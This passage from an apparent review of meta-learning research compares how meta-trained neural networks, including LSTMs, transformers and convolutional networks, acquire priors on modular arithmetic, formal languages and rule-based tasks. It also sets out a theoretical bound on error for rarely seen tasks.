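Always predicting the average remainder for the modulus would give an error of roughly 80. All the meta-trained networks had errors above 50 even when the examples covered every number from 0 to 99, which gave them a noisy copy of the whole answer. An LSTM that received the numbers as bits had the lowest error on familiar moduli, at 0.02, and the highest on unfamiliar ones, at 113.

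This result favours the training prior over a general preference for simple rules. "The remainder after division by 30" is about as short a rule as "the remainder after division by 15", so a learner that weighted rules by length should have considered both. The networks seem to have carried over what they had learned about small moduli. Bencomo and colleagues plotted the predictions of one LSTM, which resembled the remainders for training moduli even when the examples clearly contradicted them.

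The size of the errors doesn't show that the networks were Bayesian, though. Under the training prior, no remainder can exceed 19, so a predictor that follows it must have an error of at least about 18 on the larger moduli. Many other predictors would also have errors that large. The meta-trained networks also had only one step to adapt. The damage from meta-training depended on the architecture. With one step each, the multilayer perceptrons did about as well from random weights as after meta-training, while the LSTMs and transformers did much better from random weights.

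### A preference for short grammars

Networks that learn languages can be compared with an explicit Bayesian learner. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) defined a prior over formal languages by combining a few basic operations at random, such as joining two patterns or repeating one. Languages that need fewer operations are more probable. They then meta-trained LSTMs on languages drawn from this prior, adjusting only the starting weights.

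When tested on 56 languages kept out of meta-training, the meta-trained LSTMs learned from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian program built for such languages. The same architecture with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The training tasks had thus supplied a preference that the architecture lacked. Transformers benefited less from meta-training, probably because they are worse at some of the operations used to build the languages.

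The effect on English was smaller. After training on 8.5 million words of speech to children, the meta-trained networks had a perplexity of 19.67, compared with 19.75 for networks that started from random weights. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. With one thirty-second of the data and a smaller network, the difference was larger, 51.2 compared with 57.4. This fits the expectation that a learned preference matters most when data are scarce, but the pattern across network sizes was less regular. The meta-trained networks also tended to handle deeply nested English phrases better, which is consistent with the prior including a repetition operation.

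*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the LSTMs had acquired a prior at all. Part of the objection is that a prior is a distribution over hypotheses, while meta-training only moves the starting point. That matters less if the prior is meant to describe behaviour, but the networks also behaved differently from a Bayesian learner. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each new language after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 passes, the networks overfitted, which a Bayesian learner wouldn't do.

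They also tested one of the LSTMs on the language ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. The original evaluation had looked at only the 25 most frequent strings. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 a's, the network ended strings correctly for up to 38 a's and always stopped too early beyond that. The Bayesian learner had found the exact rule, which works for any length. Only about one in five million strings in this language has more than 38 a's, so mistakes on these strings hardly affect the network's loss. But its average loss over the whole language was also higher than the ideal, at 0.306 per symbol compared with 0.273.

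The limit barely moved when the amount of data changed. A network that had seen ten strings, none with more than 4 a's, was right up to 51 a's, and one that had seen 100,000 strings was right up to 45. This looks more like a counter of limited range, acquired in meta-training, than like inference about the shortest grammar. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, argue more generally that meta-training teaches networks reusable mechanisms such as counters and doesn't transfer a preference for simplicity. Both accounts predict fast learning of simple languages, because simple languages need few mechanisms. Their predictions differ on long strings, where the results favour the mechanism account.

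### Rules and their statistical traces

A network could also learn tasks generated by short rules without learning the rules. Suppose every training sequence is a six-bit palindrome, so the last three bits are the first three in reverse. The two middle bits always match, while all other neighbouring bits match half the time. A network that learned only these facts about neighbours would still have to guess the last bit, although the rule makes it the same as the first. Strings drawn at random from the 32 whose middle bits match have the same neighbour statistics, but only 8 of those 32 are palindromes.

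*Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (Kumar et al., 2020) compares tasks generated from the abstract rules of a grammar with tasks that have similar statistics but were generated without those rules. The second set was made using a method similar to masked language modelling, in which a network learns to fill in a hidden item from the items around it. Networks found these tasks easier to learn than the rule-based ones, in sharp contrast to people.

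The result suggests that the networks are biased towards statistical patterns, which neither the training prior nor a preference for short rules would predict. If training simply transferred the generating distribution to the network, the short description of the rules should have been an advantage. The result is weaker evidence about exactly how people and networks differ, because people bring a lifetime of experience with shapes and rules to such a task, while the networks started with none. The matched tasks also came from a neural network, so they may contain the very patterns that neural networks learn easily.

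A follow-up, *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (2022), calls the matched tasks "task metamers", after colours that look identical but consist of different mixtures of light. In these tasks, the player reveals tiles on a board. The main artificial learner was an LSTM trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good choices without showing the right answer. The experiments therefore cover only one training method and one type of network, and a network that learns by predicting every symbol might pick up more of the rule.

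### When training overrides architecture

Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture constrains a network less than its starting weights do, except when the network has to generalise far beyond its training tasks. The concept-learning results support this for common tasks that every architecture can learn. However, the LSTM results on Omniglot show that some architectures can't take full advantage of their training tasks.

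How common a task must be is the subject of a theorem by Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose a network's expected loss on whole training sequences is at most η bits above the ideal, and a task has prior weight w. The network's total squared error on that task is then at most about

1.1 × (log2(1/w) + η/w).

The term η/w accounts for imperfect training. If η is 0.001, it adds at most 2.6 for a task with the weight of a four-instruction BrainPhoque program. For a ten-instruction program, it allows an extra error of about 310,000. Since 256 predictions can't have a total squared error above 512, the bound then doesn't constrain the network's behaviour. The extra error is only of the order of η when averaged over tasks in their training proportions. Networks with different architectures can thus have nearly the same average loss and still behave very differently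 on a rare program. Li and Teng prove that, up to a constant factor, the bound can't be improved for a universal prior.

If a task never occurs in training, w is zero and there is no guarantee. The architecture can still help if its built-in assumptions suit the task. When Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained only on ancient alphabets, accuracy on the Omniglot test alphabets fell from 95% to 90% for convolutional networks but from 90% to 55% for transformers. A convolutional network applies the same operation at every position in an image, which is useful for any alphabet. None of the four architectures has a comparable built-in assumption about remainders, and all four failed on the larger moduli.
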